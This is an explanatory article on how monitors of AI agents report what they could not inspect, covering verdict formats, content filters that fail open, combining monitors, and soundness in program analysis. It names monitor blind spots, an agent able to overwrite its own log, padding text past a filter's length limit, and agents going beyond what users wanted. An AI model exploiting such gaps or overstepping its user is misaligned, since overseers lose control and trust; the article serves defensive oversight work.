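# Oversight tools that report the limits of their own visibility

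## What a monitor of an AI agent sees, and why no alert can mean two things

An AI agent is an AI model, usually a large language model, that acts through tools. It runs commands, edits files, fetches web pages or sends messages, and it picks each step after reading the result of the last one. Each request to a tool is a tool call. The transcript, which many papers call a trajectory, is the log of a session, including the user's instructions, the agent's messages, its tool calls and their results. Most current models also write out some reasoning before they act, called the chain of thought, which a transcript may or may not include.

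Agents typically run with the privileges of the person who started them, so an agent that misreads an instruction can delete that person's files or publish their data. A monitor is any program or model that judges an agent's actions. Some monitors apply fixed rules, while others are language models that read the transcript and assess the agent's actions.

Monitors also differ in when they act. A permission checker checks an action before it runs and can block it. One example is auto mode in Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic. In its older mode, Claude Code asks the user to approve each command or file change. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that in auto mode, a classifier (here a second language model that sorts actions into "allow" and "block") makes most of those decisions instead. Other monitors read the record after the action has run.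 They can use its results, which aren't available to a permission checker, but their alert may come after the harm.

A monitor can check a tool call both before and after it runs. *Soteria* (2026) checks agents against written safety rules. Its monitor first adds the proposed call to the history of the run, leaving the result blank, and blocks the call if the extended history breaks a rule. Once the tool has returned, the monitor fills in the result and rechecks any rule that depends on it. A rule about customer data might need this second check, since nobody knows for certain what a database query will return until it has run.

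A monitor's miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the share of harmful or unauthorised actions that it allows. Its false-block rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of acceptable actions that it stops. Lowering one tends to raise the other. Claude Code's auto mode runs a quick yes-or-no filter, then a slower pass with written reasoning over whatever the filter flags. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff, the filter alone blocked 8.5% of acceptable actions, and adding the slower pass cut that to 0.4%. On 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, the slower pass raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a larger test, in which auto mode blocked 937 of 1,053 clearly dangerous commands, a miss rate of 11%. Those commands were of a different kind from the 52 cases, so the lower miss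 rate doesn't show that auto mode improved.

A developer measures rates like these by running the monitor on a set of test cases. In real use, some actions never reach the monitor or reach it in a form it can't judge, and the measured miss rate doesn't account for them.

### Safe, unsafe, could not inspect

A monitor therefore needs three verdicts. "Safe" means it had the evidence it needed, examined it and found no problem. "Unsafe" means it examined the evidence and found a problem. "Could not inspect" means it did not see the action or lacked evidence it needed to judge it.

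Zhou, Ke and colleagues (2026) used these three outcomes in *AgentS4D*, which ran 20 agent set-ups through 328 office tasks, each with an attack planted in it. Of the 6,560 runs, 4,461 triggered at least one signal of unsafe behaviour that the researchers had fixed in advance. When no signal fired, the researchers checked whether the surviving records could support a verdict before calling the run safe. The records were sufficient for 1,971 runs. They recorded the other 128 as inconclusive, 97 of them because the agent's output files had failed to export. Without this check, the benchmark would have reported 2,099 safe runs, about 6% of them without adequate evidence.

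In this procedure, as with monitors generally, one clear signal is enough for an unsafe verdict, even if half the log is missing. But a safe verdict is a claim about everything relevant that happened, so a gap in the log can undermine it. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) states this formally: if a rule depends on a field that the log omits from every relevant entry, compliance with the rule is undecidable, however many events the log holds. For example, a log with no field for approvals cannot be used to determine whether the agent had approval.

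A different kind of failure occurs when the monitor sees the evidence of a harm but misjudges it, so the action is counted among those judged safe. Most of the auto mode misses that Anthropic looked into were like this. The classifier recognized the danger, for example a force-push (a command that can overwrite the shared history of a code project), but took an earlier user remark, such as "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), as consent to it. More evidence would probably not have fixed this. When Anthropic let the classifier also read the agent's own messages and the tool results, it did worse on cases where the agent had overstepped.

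The remedy depends on which failure occurred, so an investigator has to find out. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) traces each monitor failure through the selection of files, the evidence the monitor received and the model's judgement of that evidence. Someone who only watches for alerts can't tell the two failures apart, or tell either from a true all-clear.

When the monitor returns no verdict, a system can either let the action run (failing open) or stop it (failing closed). In a system that fails open, no alert can mean either that the monitor cleared an action or that it could not inspect the action.

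### Five reasons a monitor cannot inspect an action

Sometimes there is no alert because the monitor never received the action. Checking takes time and money, so developers exempt actions they consider low-risk. Auto mode, for example, allows file reads, searches and edits inside the project folder without consulting the classifier. That seems sensible for most such actions, and programmers can review the edits later. But if one of those edits puts a harmful line into a script that a colleague runs next week, the classifier will never have judged the edit. Other actions are left out by accident, and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) collects several such cases from leading AI companies.

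The record a monitor receives of an action may also be incomplete or inaccurate. Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSpy*, describe an agent that runs a helper script, which reads the user's private login keys and uploads them. The transcript contains one command, but not the files that the script read or any trace of the computer that received them. Nian and colleagues describe a similar case in which a log shows that the agent called a database but omits the query and the data that came back. They also point out that a missing entry is ambiguous, because the step may not have happened or may not have been recorded. Inaccurate records are worse in one respect, because they can leave no gap to notice. If an agent can write to its own log, it can replace the command it ran with a harmless one.

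A monitor can also miss evidence that exists, because its designers withhold it or the software cuts it for length. Anthropic strips the agent's own messages from what the auto mode classifier reads, so that those messages can't lead the classifier to a bad decision. It also strips tool results, because a web page or file may contain planted instructions (an attack called prompt injection). As a result, the classifier's input doesn't always show where something came from. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never named that job, the input doesn't show whether the agent found the name in a query or made it up. A language model can only process a limited amount of text at once, and a monitor that drops the oldest part of a long session might drop the message in which the user said to leave the production database alone.

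A monitor can also have a full and accurate transcript that does not settle the question. Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026), in *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, give the example of an agent that a user asks to email a slide deck to an internal group. The agent does so, but the group's membership list includes an outside address, so the deck leaves the company. Nothing in the transcript shows this, so someone has to look up the list to find out.

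Setia and colleagues compared a language-model judge that read only the transcript with one that could query the files and other data the agent left behind. Across two test environments with 66 confirmed harms, the transcript judge caught 53%. Adding the second judge's alarms raised that to 94%. On a third set of 61 harms, the gain was much smaller, from 67% to 77%, and the second judge raised false alarms on 14 of 86 harmless runs, compared with 6 for the transcript judge.

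Missing evidence may not explain the whole gap. In 27 of its 31 misses in the first two environments, the transcript judge's stated reasons included that the action looked authorised, routine or in line with instructions. Some of these misses may be ordinary misjudgements of evidence in the transcript, though nobody has yet checked the stated reasons by hand. The line between inconclusive evidence and a monitor's mistake is blurry, and a judge that answers "no harm" in both cases does not make it clearer.

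The last cause is that the monitor timed out, crashed or refused to answer. Anthropic's *Error reference* for Claude Code lists a message for when the classifier model is overloaded, which says that auto mode "cannot determine the safety of" the action for now, and another for when the classifier's reply is unreadable. A language model used as a monitor could also refuse because, for example, a transcript full of attack code resembles a request for help with an attack.

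Some of these causes are much easier for software to detect than others. A timeout produces an error, and a program can count the words in a transcript before cutting any. An action that never reached the monitor leaves no record there, so someone has to count actions independently and compare the totals. Inconclusive evidence is even harder to detect, because recognising it takes the same kind of judgement as reaching a verdict.

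### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a company's agents take 10,000 actions in a day. The monitor marks 9,650 of them safe, flags 50, and cannot inspect the other 300, which run anyway because the system fails open. Suppose 0.02% of the actions marked safe are harmful, as are 1% of the uninspected ones.

| Outcome | Actions | Harm rate | Expected harmful actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged safe | 9,650 | 0.02% | 1.93 |
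| Could not inspect | 300 | 1% | 3.00 |
| All actions without an alert | 9,950 | about 0.05% | 4.93 |

The company's dashboard shows 9,950 actions without an alert. Uninspected actions make up 3% of these but account for about 61% of the expected cases of harm among them (3 of 4.93).

This result depends heavily on the 1% figure. If the monitor misses one in ten of the harmful actions it examines, then 1.93 misses imply about 19 harmful actions among the 9,700 it inspected, a rate of 0.2%. If the 300 uninspected actions were a random sample of the agents' activity, they would have the same rate and would include about 0.6 expected harmful actions, or 24% of the harmful actions that raised no alert. Even then, an uninspected action would be ten times as likely to be harmful as one the monitor judged safe, simply because it has not been filtered.

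The true rate could be higher or lower than that. It may be close to zero if the 300 are mostly file reads that the developers exempted for good reason. It will be higher if the gaps tend to occur around helper scripts and very long sessions, or if an agent or an attacker has learned where the gaps are. If their harm rate reaches about 0.64%, the 300 account for half of the harm that raises no alert.

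The difference affects what the company should do next. Halving the monitor's miss rate would prevent about one harmful action a day. Having the existing monitor inspect the 300 uninspected actions would prevent about 2.7, if it also misses one in ten of the harmful actions there. Or suppose the company has staff who can review 300 actions by hand and recognise every harmful one. They would find 0.15 harmful actions on average if they reviewed a random sample of the 9,950, but three if they reviewed the uninspected 300.

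If a dashboard shows only the number of actions without an alert, the company can't tell how many of them the monitor inspected. Another company could show the same 9,950 after inspecting every one. *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (Solozobov, 2026) makes a similar complaint about published safety tests, where the same score can rest on a detailed record of the run or on little more than a success flag.

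Can a monitor distinguish these states, including those that produce no error? How much should it hand over to people when it cannot see?

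## Verdict formats that separate "no problem found" from "not checked"

A monitor may read half of a script, find nothing wrong in that half, and be unable to open the rest. A single verdict field can hold "safe" or "could not inspect", but whoever acts on the verdict needs both facts. So a useful record has one field for the judgement and another for what the monitor examined.

Suppose a coding agent wants to run a script called cleanup.sh, which deletes temporary files. A monitor that scans scripts might write this record:

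| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Action | Run cleanup.sh |
| Judgement | No problem found |
| Examined | The command; all 41 lines of cleanup.sh |
| Not examined | A second script, which line 30 downloads and runs |
| Reason | The second script is not on the machine yet |
| Verdict | Could not inspect |

The last row follows from the others because the second script could still be harmful. The record also lets a reviewer see that the next step is to fetch and read the second script. Given only "unknown", the reviewer would have to start again from line 1.

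### Formats from program analysis, security checks and auditing

Static analysers look for faults in a program's code without running it. Many write their findings in a shared file format called SARIF (Static Analysis Results Interchange Format). In the SARIF standard (OASIS, 2023), each result has a "kind" with one of six values: "pass", "fail", "open", "review", "notApplicable" and "informational".

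An email in OASIS's *Change draft for #317*, a discussion among the standard's drafters, explains that the result "open" is meant for tools that work by proof. Such a tool can sometimes prove that the code breaks a rule or that it doesn't. When it detects no violation but is "unable to prove that there was no violation", the result is "open". The user should then add assertions (statements in the code about what must be true at that point) so that the tool can decide. Runtime verification, which checks a program's behaviour against a formal rule as it runs, has a similar third value.

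"notApplicable" means that the rule has nothing to apply to, like a rule about database queries in a program with no database. Keeping it separate from "open" is useful because a "notApplicable" result needs no follow-up.

If a tool leaves out the kind, the default is "fail". That seems right, since a careless omission then causes a false alarm rather than a false all-clear. None of the six kinds covers an analyser that crashed. The standard does let a tool put a null value in place of its list of runs to show that a catastrophic error occurred while it was writing the file, but the schema, which other programs use to check that a SARIF file is valid, did not originally allow this. Until OASIS's *Static Analysis Results Interchange Format (SARIF) Version 2.1.0 Errata 01* (2023) corrected the schema, more than three years after the standard came out, a program that followed the schema would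 have rejected a file in which a tool reported its own failure.

XCCDF (Extensible Configuration Checklist Description Format; Waltermire, Schmidt and colleagues, 2012) is a format for listing security rules, such as a minimum password length, and recording the results of checking computers against them. It distinguishes more kinds of "not checked" than SARIF does. According to the manual for one scanner, Broadcom's *Results Reported by the Scanner*, "not checked" means that the rule comes with no automated check, "making it impossible for the scanner to perform a compliance check". "Error" means that something went wrong during the check. "Unknown" can mean that the scanner could not find the setting it was supposed to evaluate.

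These call for different responses. A person has to check the first kind of rule by hand, while an error may go away if someone runs the scan again. For an unknown, someone has to find out why the setting was missing. But the labels alone don't make this clear. In *scan-result question* (2014), a message to a mailing list for users of such scans, Luke Kordell asked how "not checked", "not applicable", "unknown" and "not selected" differ, and how to find the cause of an error. A plain-language reason next to the status, as in the record for cleanup.sh, would have answered both questions.

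Financial auditors also treat missing evidence as a result of its own. IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 705 (Revised May 2026)*, the Irish edition of an international standard, gives two grounds for departing from a clean opinion on a company's accounts. Either the evidence shows that the accounts are "not free from material misstatement", or the auditor is "unable to obtain sufficient appropriate audit evidence" to conclude that they are. (A misstatement is material if it could affect the decisions of people who rely on the accounts.)

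The type of opinion then depends on how pervasive the problem is. Under *SA 705 (Revised)*, the Indian edition, an auditor gives an adverse opinion when misstatements are "both material and pervasive". The auditor gives a disclaimer of opinion when evidence is lacking and any undetected misstatements could be just as pervasive. Adverse and clean opinions both require sufficient evidence, so a disclaimer is not a milder adverse opinion.

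Auditors give a "qualified" opinion both when they find a misstatement and when they could not check for one, if the problem is material but confined to part of the accounts. Readers have to turn to the stated reasons to learn which happened.

| Situation | SARIF | XCCDF | Audit opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examined, no problem found | pass | pass | clean |
| Problem found | fail | fail | adverse or qualified |
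| Evidence did not settle it | open, review | unknown | disclaimer or qualified |
| Check did not run or did not finish | no kind for this | notchecked, error | disclaimer or qualified |
| Rule does not apply | notApplicable | notapplicable | no equivalent |

Auditors weigh how much a gap could hide, which the two software formats don't require, but which matters for monitors too. If the scanner had been unable to open a text file of licence terms, the gap would hardly affect the verdict on cleanup.sh. An unread second script that will run with the user's privileges is a more serious gap, because it could do anything the user can.

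### What deployed content filters report when they fail

Microsoft and Google sell filters that screen the text going into and out of a language model. These filters judge text, not actions, but a developer who uses one needs to know the same thing as someone running a permission checker, which is what happens when the tool gives no answer. Both companies document that the request can then go through unscreened.

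Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes the filter in its Azure cloud service, which runs each prompt and each reply through a set of classifiers. If the filter is down or takes too long, "your request still completes without content filtering". The response has HTTP status 200, the standard code for success, but its content_filter_results section contains an error entry showing that the filter did not run. The entry has the code "content_filter_error" and the message "The contents are not filtered". Microsoft advises developers to check for it.

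A developer who overlooks that advice may never notice the failures. In Microsoft's examples, a reply that passed every filter contains no moderation details, so an application that only looks for signs of a block will treat screened and unscreened replies alike. A developer could also use the wrong field name, because Microsoft's page for a related service spells it content_filter_result, without the final "s". Code that looks for the wrong name would find no error and continue running.

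Google's filter, Model Armor, screens for prompt injection, harmful content, malicious links and sensitive data. Applications that call it directly get a fuller result, described in Google Cloud's *SanitizationResult*. One field gives the match state, MATCH_FOUND or NO_MATCH_FOUND. Another gives the invocation result: SUCCESS if every filter ran, PARTIAL if some were skipped or failed, and FAILURE if all were skipped or failed. Each filter's result also shows whether that filter ran and can include a message explaining why it didn't.

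This is close to the two-field record above. A match means "unsafe". No match means "safe" if the invocation result is SUCCESS, and "could not inspect" if it is PARTIAL or FAILURE. Google weakens the format by defining NO_MATCH_FOUND as no filter having matched and adding, "In other words, input passed all filters." If the prompt injection filter crashes and the others find nothing, no filter has matched, but the input hasn't passed the one that crashed. A developer who reads only the first field won't know that a filter failed.

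Less of this information reaches the application when Google's platform for running models calls Model Armor automatically. According to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, the platform skips the screening and continues with the request if Model Armor is unreachable, has an internal error, or is not available in the region. Google acknowledges that this "can occasionally expose unscreened prompts or responses". Customers can see the screening results only if they turn on logging. Promptfoo's *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor*, a guide from a company that makes software for testing AI applications, warns that a reply with no block signal doesn't prove that screening ran. It recommends counting skipped and failed screenings separately from clean ones.

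Google says it built the integration for high availability, and a chatbot that stopped working whenever its filter did would annoy many customers. For a chatbot that recommends recipes, failing open is probably fine. It is harder to defend for an agent that can delete files or send money, especially if an attacker can overload the filter. Customers need to know how often the filter fails to run to decide sensibly whether to fail open.

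### Combining several monitors

Many systems run more than one monitor on the same action, so they need a rule for combining verdicts when some are missing. The logician Stephen Kleene developed a suitable rule in the 1930s for a logic with three values: true, false and unknown.

In Kleene's logic, "unknown" stands for a value that is either true or false, though nobody knows which. A statement that combines it with other values is true if it would be true either way, false if it would be false either way, and unknown otherwise.

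Suppose an action is safe only if every monitor would clear it. When one monitor returns "safe" and another could not inspect, the result depends on what the second would have found, so the combined verdict is "could not inspect". When one returns "unsafe" and another could not inspect, the action is unsafe whatever the second would have found. To put this in numbers, let unsafe be 0, could not inspect be ½ and safe be 1. The combined verdict is then the lowest of the individual ones:

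v = min(v₁, v₂, …, vₙ)

The cleanup.sh example can be extended to three monitors. The first compares the command with a list of forbidden commands. The second is the script scanner. The third is a language model that reads the user's messages and judges whether the user authorised the action.

| Case | Command list | Script scanner | Authorisation | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The script is complete and harmless | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe |
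| The script downloads a second script | Safe | Could not inspect | Safe | Could not inspect |
| It downloads a second script, and the user has said to delete nothing | Safe | Could not inspect | Unsafe | Unsafe |

A majority vote would clear the second case by two votes to none, and a system that lets an action run unless a monitor objects would clear it too. Under Kleene's rule, the case stays undecided until someone reads the second script. In the third case, the system can block the action without waiting for the scanner, because nothing the scanner finds could change the result. In general, once the combined verdict is "safe" or "unsafe", filling in a missing verdict never reverses it.

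Model Armor applies the same rule to a single text that is too long to screen in full. According to Google Cloud's page on the service's limits, a filter returns MATCH_FOUND if it finds a match in such a text. Otherwise, it returns EXECUTION_SKIPPED, with a message that the text exceeded the limit. The *Model Armor release notes* show that Google introduced this kind of status in July 2025. In August 2026, it raised the limit for most filters to 65,536 tokens (about 262,000 characters), so fewer texts are now marked as skipped.

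The same logic can turn a positive finding into an unknown. Since September 2026, Model Armor customers have been able to write exclusion rules, such as lists of phrases that keep setting off false alarms. An alarm then stands only if a filter matches and no exclusion rule covers the match. But Model Armor compares only the first 130,000 tokens of a text with the exclusion rules. If a filter matches a longer text and no rule applies within that part, the filter returns EXECUTION_SKIPPED. This is correct, since a rule might have applied later in the text, but an application that lets skipped texts through would let this one through despite the match. An attacker might exploit this by padding a malicious text past the limit. An application that uses exclusion rules should therefore probably stop skipped texts, or at least hold them for review.

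Kleene's rule has two drawbacks. The first is that unknown verdicts become more common as monitors are added. If each of three monitors can inspect 99% of actions, and their gaps are independent, only 97% of actions can be inspected by all three. With 20 monitors, the figure is 82%. In practice the gaps probably overlap, because several monitors might fail on the same very long session, and the loss would then be smaller. The second drawback is that false alarms also become more common, since one mistaken "unsafe" is enough to block an action.

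The second is that the rule assumes each monitor checks something different. Suppose the company adds a second scanner that can download files before the agent runs them. If it reads both scripts and finds nothing wrong, it has completed the check that the first scanner couldn't. Taking the lowest verdict would still give "could not inspect", and a reviewer would waste time on a script that the second scanner had already cleared. The company should use the second scanner's verdict instead, but its software can only tell when to do this if each monitor records what it examined.

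### How "not checked" turns into "pass"

A verdict usually passes through several programs before a person sees it, and each keeps only the fields its format includes. Suppose a scanner is set to check a server against 100 security rules. The server passes 40, and the other 60 come back as "not checked". A dashboard that divides passes by passes plus failures will show 100%. If it divided by all 100 rules, it would show 40%, which is also misleading because it suggests that the server failed the other 60. The dashboard needs to show both that the scanner checked 40 of the 100 rules and that the server passed all 40.

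Sometimes a deliberate setting removes this distinction. Google Cloud's *TemplateMetadata* documents a Model Armor option called ignore_partial_invocation_failures. When it is on, "partial detector failures should be ignored". A customer might reasonably want this if one unreliable filter keeps interrupting the service. Google does copy the setting into each result, so anyone who reads the full result later can see that it was on.

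A tool can also make the opposite error and report a passed check as a problem. GitLab's *SARIF "kind" not handled* is a bug report about a program that converts SARIF files for use in GitLab, a platform for software development. The program ignored the "kind" field and so treated every result as a vulnerability, even a "pass". The person who reported the bug proposed dropping "pass", "informational" and "notApplicable" results, and treating "open" and "review" as "fail". This is cautious, because no unproven result would disappear. But programmers would see a vulnerability where the analyser had only failed to find a proof, and if this happened often, they might start to ignore the list.

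Retire.js is a free program that searches software projects for JavaScript libraries with known security holes. It compares the libraries it finds with a list of vulnerabilities, which it can download from a server. The `--insecure` option makes it accept the list even if it can't verify the server's security certificate. A company that keeps the list on an internal server may need this option, but it also lets someone who intercepts the connection supply an empty list. The scan would then find no vulnerabilities, and nothing would look wrong.

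According to its *Changelog*, Retire.js added the `--insecure` option in version 2.2.0, but its reports did not mention the option until version 5.6.0. In between, a scan could produce the same report whether or not it had verified the source of its vulnerability list, so a colleague who later received the report could not tell from it whether the option had been used. Version 5.5.0 made the reports name the sources of the vulnerability lists, and version 5.6.0 added a note that certificate errors were ignored. The developers kept the option, so people who relied on it could still use it.

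The note appears only when the option is on, so a report without it is still ambiguous. It may come from a scan that verified the certificate or from an older version of the program. A field that always appeared, with the value true or false, would be clearer. Developers can test their own monitors for this kind of fault by running the same case twice, once with a check on and once with it off. If the two outputs are identical, readers can't tell whether the check ran.

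### A status depends on noticing the gap

Even a well-designed format can give a wrong status. Model Armor reports when a text is too long for a filter. But it scans only the first 256 links in a text, and Google's page on limits describes no status for a text that exceeds that limit. A developer would have to count the links to know whether any went unscanned.

The script scanner has a harder task. It marked cleanup.sh as "could not inspect" because line 30 plainly downloads another script. If the script had instead assembled the download command from pieces of text as it ran, the scanner might have missed it. It would then have filled in every field of the record, listing all 41 lines as examined and nothing as missing, and returned an unfounded verdict of "safe".

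A language model used as a monitor can also fill in a "not examined" field, but it may overlook a missing file just as it may overlook a harmful command. Proof-based tools handle gaps better because they return "pass" only when they have a proof. If a gap blocks the proof, they return "open", even if they cannot identify what was missing.

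## Soundness: how program analysers report what they cannot decide

A tool that returns "pass" only when it has a proof will leave some programs undecided, however well its developers build it. This follows from a theorem, and program analysis researchers have worked with its consequences for decades.

An analyser is sound if, whenever it clears a program, no run of that program can show the fault it checks for. It is complete if every fault it reports can really occur. An unsound analyser misses bugs, and an incomplete one raises false alarms. Neither term covers how often the analyser gives an answer, so a useless one that returned "unknown" for every program would be both sound and complete.

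### Rice's theorem

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a proof that no algorithm can decide, for every program, any non-trivial property of what programs do. "Non-trivial" means that some programs have the property and others lack it. The theorem applies to questions about behaviour, such as whether a program ever deletes anything, but not to questions about a program's text, such as whether it contains the word "delete", which a simple search can answer.

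To see why, suppose an analyser could always tell whether a program will delete a folder called "photos". Take any program P, and write a new program that first runs P in a sealed environment, where P can't touch any real files, and then deletes "photos". The new program deletes the folder only if P finishes. So the analyser could be used to find out whether P finishes or runs forever. But Alan Turing had proved in 1936 that no program can do that for every P, so the analyser can't exist. (Strictly, Rice's theorem is about the outputs a program computes, but the same argument works for its actions.)

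An analyser that always stops and always answers "safe" or "unsafe" must therefore get some programs wrong, by missing bugs, raising false alarms or both. An analyser can avoid both kinds of error only by answering "unknown" for some programs or by running forever on them, which in practice ends in a timeout.

The theorem doesn't establish how many programs are undecidable in this way, and many everyday ones are easy to decide. Real computers have finite memory, which makes these questions decidable in principle, but there are usually far too many possible states to check one by one.

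### Assuming the worst about a folder name

Suppose an agent wants to run this command:

`rm -r "$(cat target.txt)"`

The shell, the program that carries out typed commands, reads a name from the file target.txt and deletes the folder with that name and its contents. An analyser that has only the command can't determine that name. To be sound, it must assume that the command might delete any folder the user is able to delete, so it can't rule out a deletion outside the project, even if target.txt contains only the name of a temporary folder.

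This is called over-approximation. The analyser considers every run that could happen, plus some that couldn't, because it can't tell them apart. With more information, it can rule out some of these runs. If the script first checks that the name is one of three build folders, and stops otherwise, the analyser needs to consider only those three. It could also read target.txt itself, but its verdict would then depend on no other program changing the file before the command runs.

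A sound analyser considers every run of the program that can really happen, and may also consider runs that cannot. If none of the runs it considers is harmful, it has proved the program safe. If it finds a harmful run, that run may be one that cannot happen, in which case the alarm is false.

Testing works in the opposite direction. The set T of runs that a tester tries is only part of R, so a harmful run in T is a real one, but finding none proves nothing about the rest. A tool that does both can return three sound verdicts:

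- safe, if A ∩ B is empty
- unsafe, if T ∩ B is not empty
- unknown, in every other case

SARIF's "open" is meant for the last of these. In the example, the analyser could move the command out of "unknown" by finding either a limit on the folder name or a real run in which the name points outside the project.

### Soundiness

Over-approximation can make an analyser useless. In slides on soundness, Yannis Smaragdakis of the University of Athens gives an example much like the folder name. A Java program can load a piece of code, called a class, whose name it reads from a string. An analyser that allowed for every possible class would be "too imprecise". It would also be slow, because it would have to work out what each one might do.

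Most developers therefore accept some unsoundness. In a 2015 manifesto, *In Defense of Soundiness*, Benjamin Livshits and colleagues wrote that they knew of no realistic tool for analysing whole programs that avoids deliberately unsound choices. A typical tool over-approximates most of a programming language but ignores a few features that are hard to analyse, such as JavaScript's eval, which runs a string as code. If the tool can't work out what the string will be, it may treat eval as doing nothing. In the folder example, this would be like assuming that a command with an unknown target deletes no folder.

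The manifesto uses "soundy" for tools that are sound except for certain language features they ignore. It asks developers to state which features their tools ignore and to measure how much that affects the results. It accepts such tools because a fully sound one would often be too slow or raise too many false alarms. A tool may be "sound modulo eval", meaning sound for programs that don't use eval, but few large JavaScript programs avoid it entirely. In the worst case, ignoring a feature leaves most of the program unanalysed.

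Livshits and colleagues list security analysis among the uses that can tolerate unsoundness. I think whether it can depends on who wrote the code. A tool that looks for accidental security holes is useful even if it misses some. But a permission checker may face commands that come from planted instructions, and whoever planted them can also read the list of features the checker ignores, so an assumption that almost always holds in ordinary code may fail for the commands the checker most needs to catch.

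An analyser's list of deliberate shortcuts also won't include unintended ones. In *Differentially Testing*, Klinger, Christakis and Wüstholz (2019) compared the warnings that six leading analysers gave on about 26,000 programs. They found problems with soundness or precision (how well a tool avoids false alarms) in four of the six.

### Measuring how often the assumptions fail

Christakis, Müller and Wüstholz (2015), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Deliberate Unsoundness in a Static Program Analyzer*, did the kind of measurement called for in the manifesto. They studied Clousot, a widely used commercial analyser for Microsoft .NET programs. Over two years, they listed its unsound assumptions by reading publications, testing the tool and talking to its designers.

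They then wrote software that inserts an "assumed P" statement into a program wherever Clousot relies on a property P without checking it. For example, Clousot ignores overflow, which happens when a number grows too large for the space that holds it and wraps round to a wrong value. Before an addition that might overflow, the software inserts the assumption that the result equals the true sum.

The researchers applied this to 978 methods (named blocks of code) from six open-source projects. In 326 of them (33%), Clousot made none of the listed assumptions. Many of those 326 were tiny methods that only read or set a value, so the share of code that Clousot analysed soundly was probably lower than 33%.

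To find out how often the assumptions failed, they turned each statement into a check that writes to a log, and ran the projects' own tests. The tests reached 396 of the 652 methods that contained assumptions. At least one assumption failed in 55 of these, about 14% overall, but the rate varied a lot between projects:

| Project | Methods with assumptions that the tests reached | Methods where an assumption failed |
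|---|---|---|
| BCrypt.Net (password hashing) | 12 | 1 (8.3%) |
| Boogie (program verification) | 119 | 2 (1.7%) |
| ClueBuddy (board game) | 67 | 16 (23.9%) |
| Codekicker.BBCode (text conversion) | 58 | 2 (3.4%) |
| DSA (data structures) | 99 | 26 (26.3%) |
| Scrabble (word game) | 41 | 8 (19.5%) |

A failed assumption doesn't always hide a bug. The researchers inspected the 55 methods by hand and found no error that Clousot had missed because of the 70 failed assumptions in them. In BCrypt.Net, the overflow assumption failed more than 100 million times, in about 31% of the checks, but all the failures came from four statements in one loop. The code there switches off overflow errors, which suggests that its programmers expected overflow. In the other five projects, the overflow assumption never failed.

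This is good evidence that Clousot's shortcuts did little harm in these projects, but weaker evidence about code in general. Nobody had written the projects' code to deceive Clousot. The projects also passed all their tests, so their programmers had already fixed any bugs the tests had exposed. Christakis and colleagues did look beyond the tested runs when they inspected the methods, but they inserted no statements for several other assumptions, such as that no other part of the program interferes at the same time.

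Their method would work for agent monitors too. A monitor might clear the deletion command on the assumption that target.txt names a folder inside the project. If the system logs that assumption and checks the name when the command runs, the developers can learn how often the assumption is wrong. Here they could also stop the command when the check fails.

### What a wrong answer should cost

If "unknown" is an acceptable answer, a tool's developers need a reason not to overuse it, and also a reason not to guess. SV-COMP, a competition for software verification tools, provides both through its scoring. Each tool receives a program and a specification, and has 15 minutes of processor time to decide whether the program satisfies it. SV-COMP's *Call for Participation* sets these scores:

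| Answer | If correct | If wrong |
|---|---|---|
| True (the program satisfies the specification) | +2 | −32 |
| False (the program violates it) | +1 | −16 |
| Unknown, including crashes and timeouts | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a tool's developers believe that the program satisfies the specification with probability p. The expected score for answering "true" is

2p − 32(1 − p) = 34p − 32

This is above zero, the score for "unknown", only if p is greater than 32/34, or about 94.1%. At 90% confidence, 100 answers of "true" would earn 180 points for the 90 correct ones and lose 320 for the 10 wrong ones, a total of −140.

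A "false" answer gains or loses half as many points as a "true" answer, but the ratio of loss to gain is the same, so the threshold is too. If q is the probability that the program violates the specification, the expected score is q − 16(1 − q) = 17q − 16, which is positive only when q is above 16/17, again about 94.1%. To maximise its expected score, a tool should therefore answer "true" when p is above 94.1%, "false" when p is below 5.9%, and "unknown" in between. In general, if a correct answer gains g points and a wrong one loses l, answering has a positive expected score when confidence is above l/(g + l).

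The real threshold is somewhat higher because, in most categories, a tool must support its answer with a "witness", a file that helps another program check the result. If no checker confirms the witness, the answer doesn't count as correct.

The organisers want a tool that guesses at random to score below zero, and so below a tool that always returns "unknown". A tool that always returns "unknown" still scores lower than any tool that can reliably solve even a few tasks.

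### Rules about a program that is still running

Static analysis considers all the ways a program could run, whereas runtime verification follows a single run as events arrive. Runtime verification is closer to what an agent monitor does, and it has undecided cases of its own because the run isn't over yet.

*Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, by Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, describes a monitor that checks a program's run against a rule written in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for specifying the order of events. After each event, the monitor reports true if the rule holds in every possible continuation of the run, false if it holds in none, and inconclusive otherwise.

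One of their examples is a rule that a program must not start new threads (parallel strands of work) until it has finished initialising. The rule "never delete before a backup" has the same form:

(¬delete) U backup

The symbol ¬ means "not" and U means "until", so the formula requires no deletion until a backup has happened. (It also requires that a backup happens eventually, but no finite record can show a breach of that part.)

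| Events so far | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| read, edit | Inconclusive | Either a backup or a deletion could come next |
| read, backup | True | The rule holds whatever happens later |
| read, delete | False | A later backup can't undo the breach |
| backup, delete | True | The backup came before the deletion |

The monitor for this rule needs only three states. It starts in "inconclusive" and moves to "true" or "false" at the first backup or deletion, after which it can stop running. After one backup, the rule lets the agent delete anything, including files it created after the backup. The monitor's verdict would still be correct, but whoever wrote the rule probably wanted something stricter.

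Some useful rules can never be confirmed during a run. "Never delete the production database" becomes false at the first such deletion, but until then the verdict is inconclusive, however long the agent behaves well. This is so even if the monitor has examined every event so far, because the agent could still break the rule later. An agent monitor should therefore report "no violation up to 3 p.m." separately from "could not inspect".

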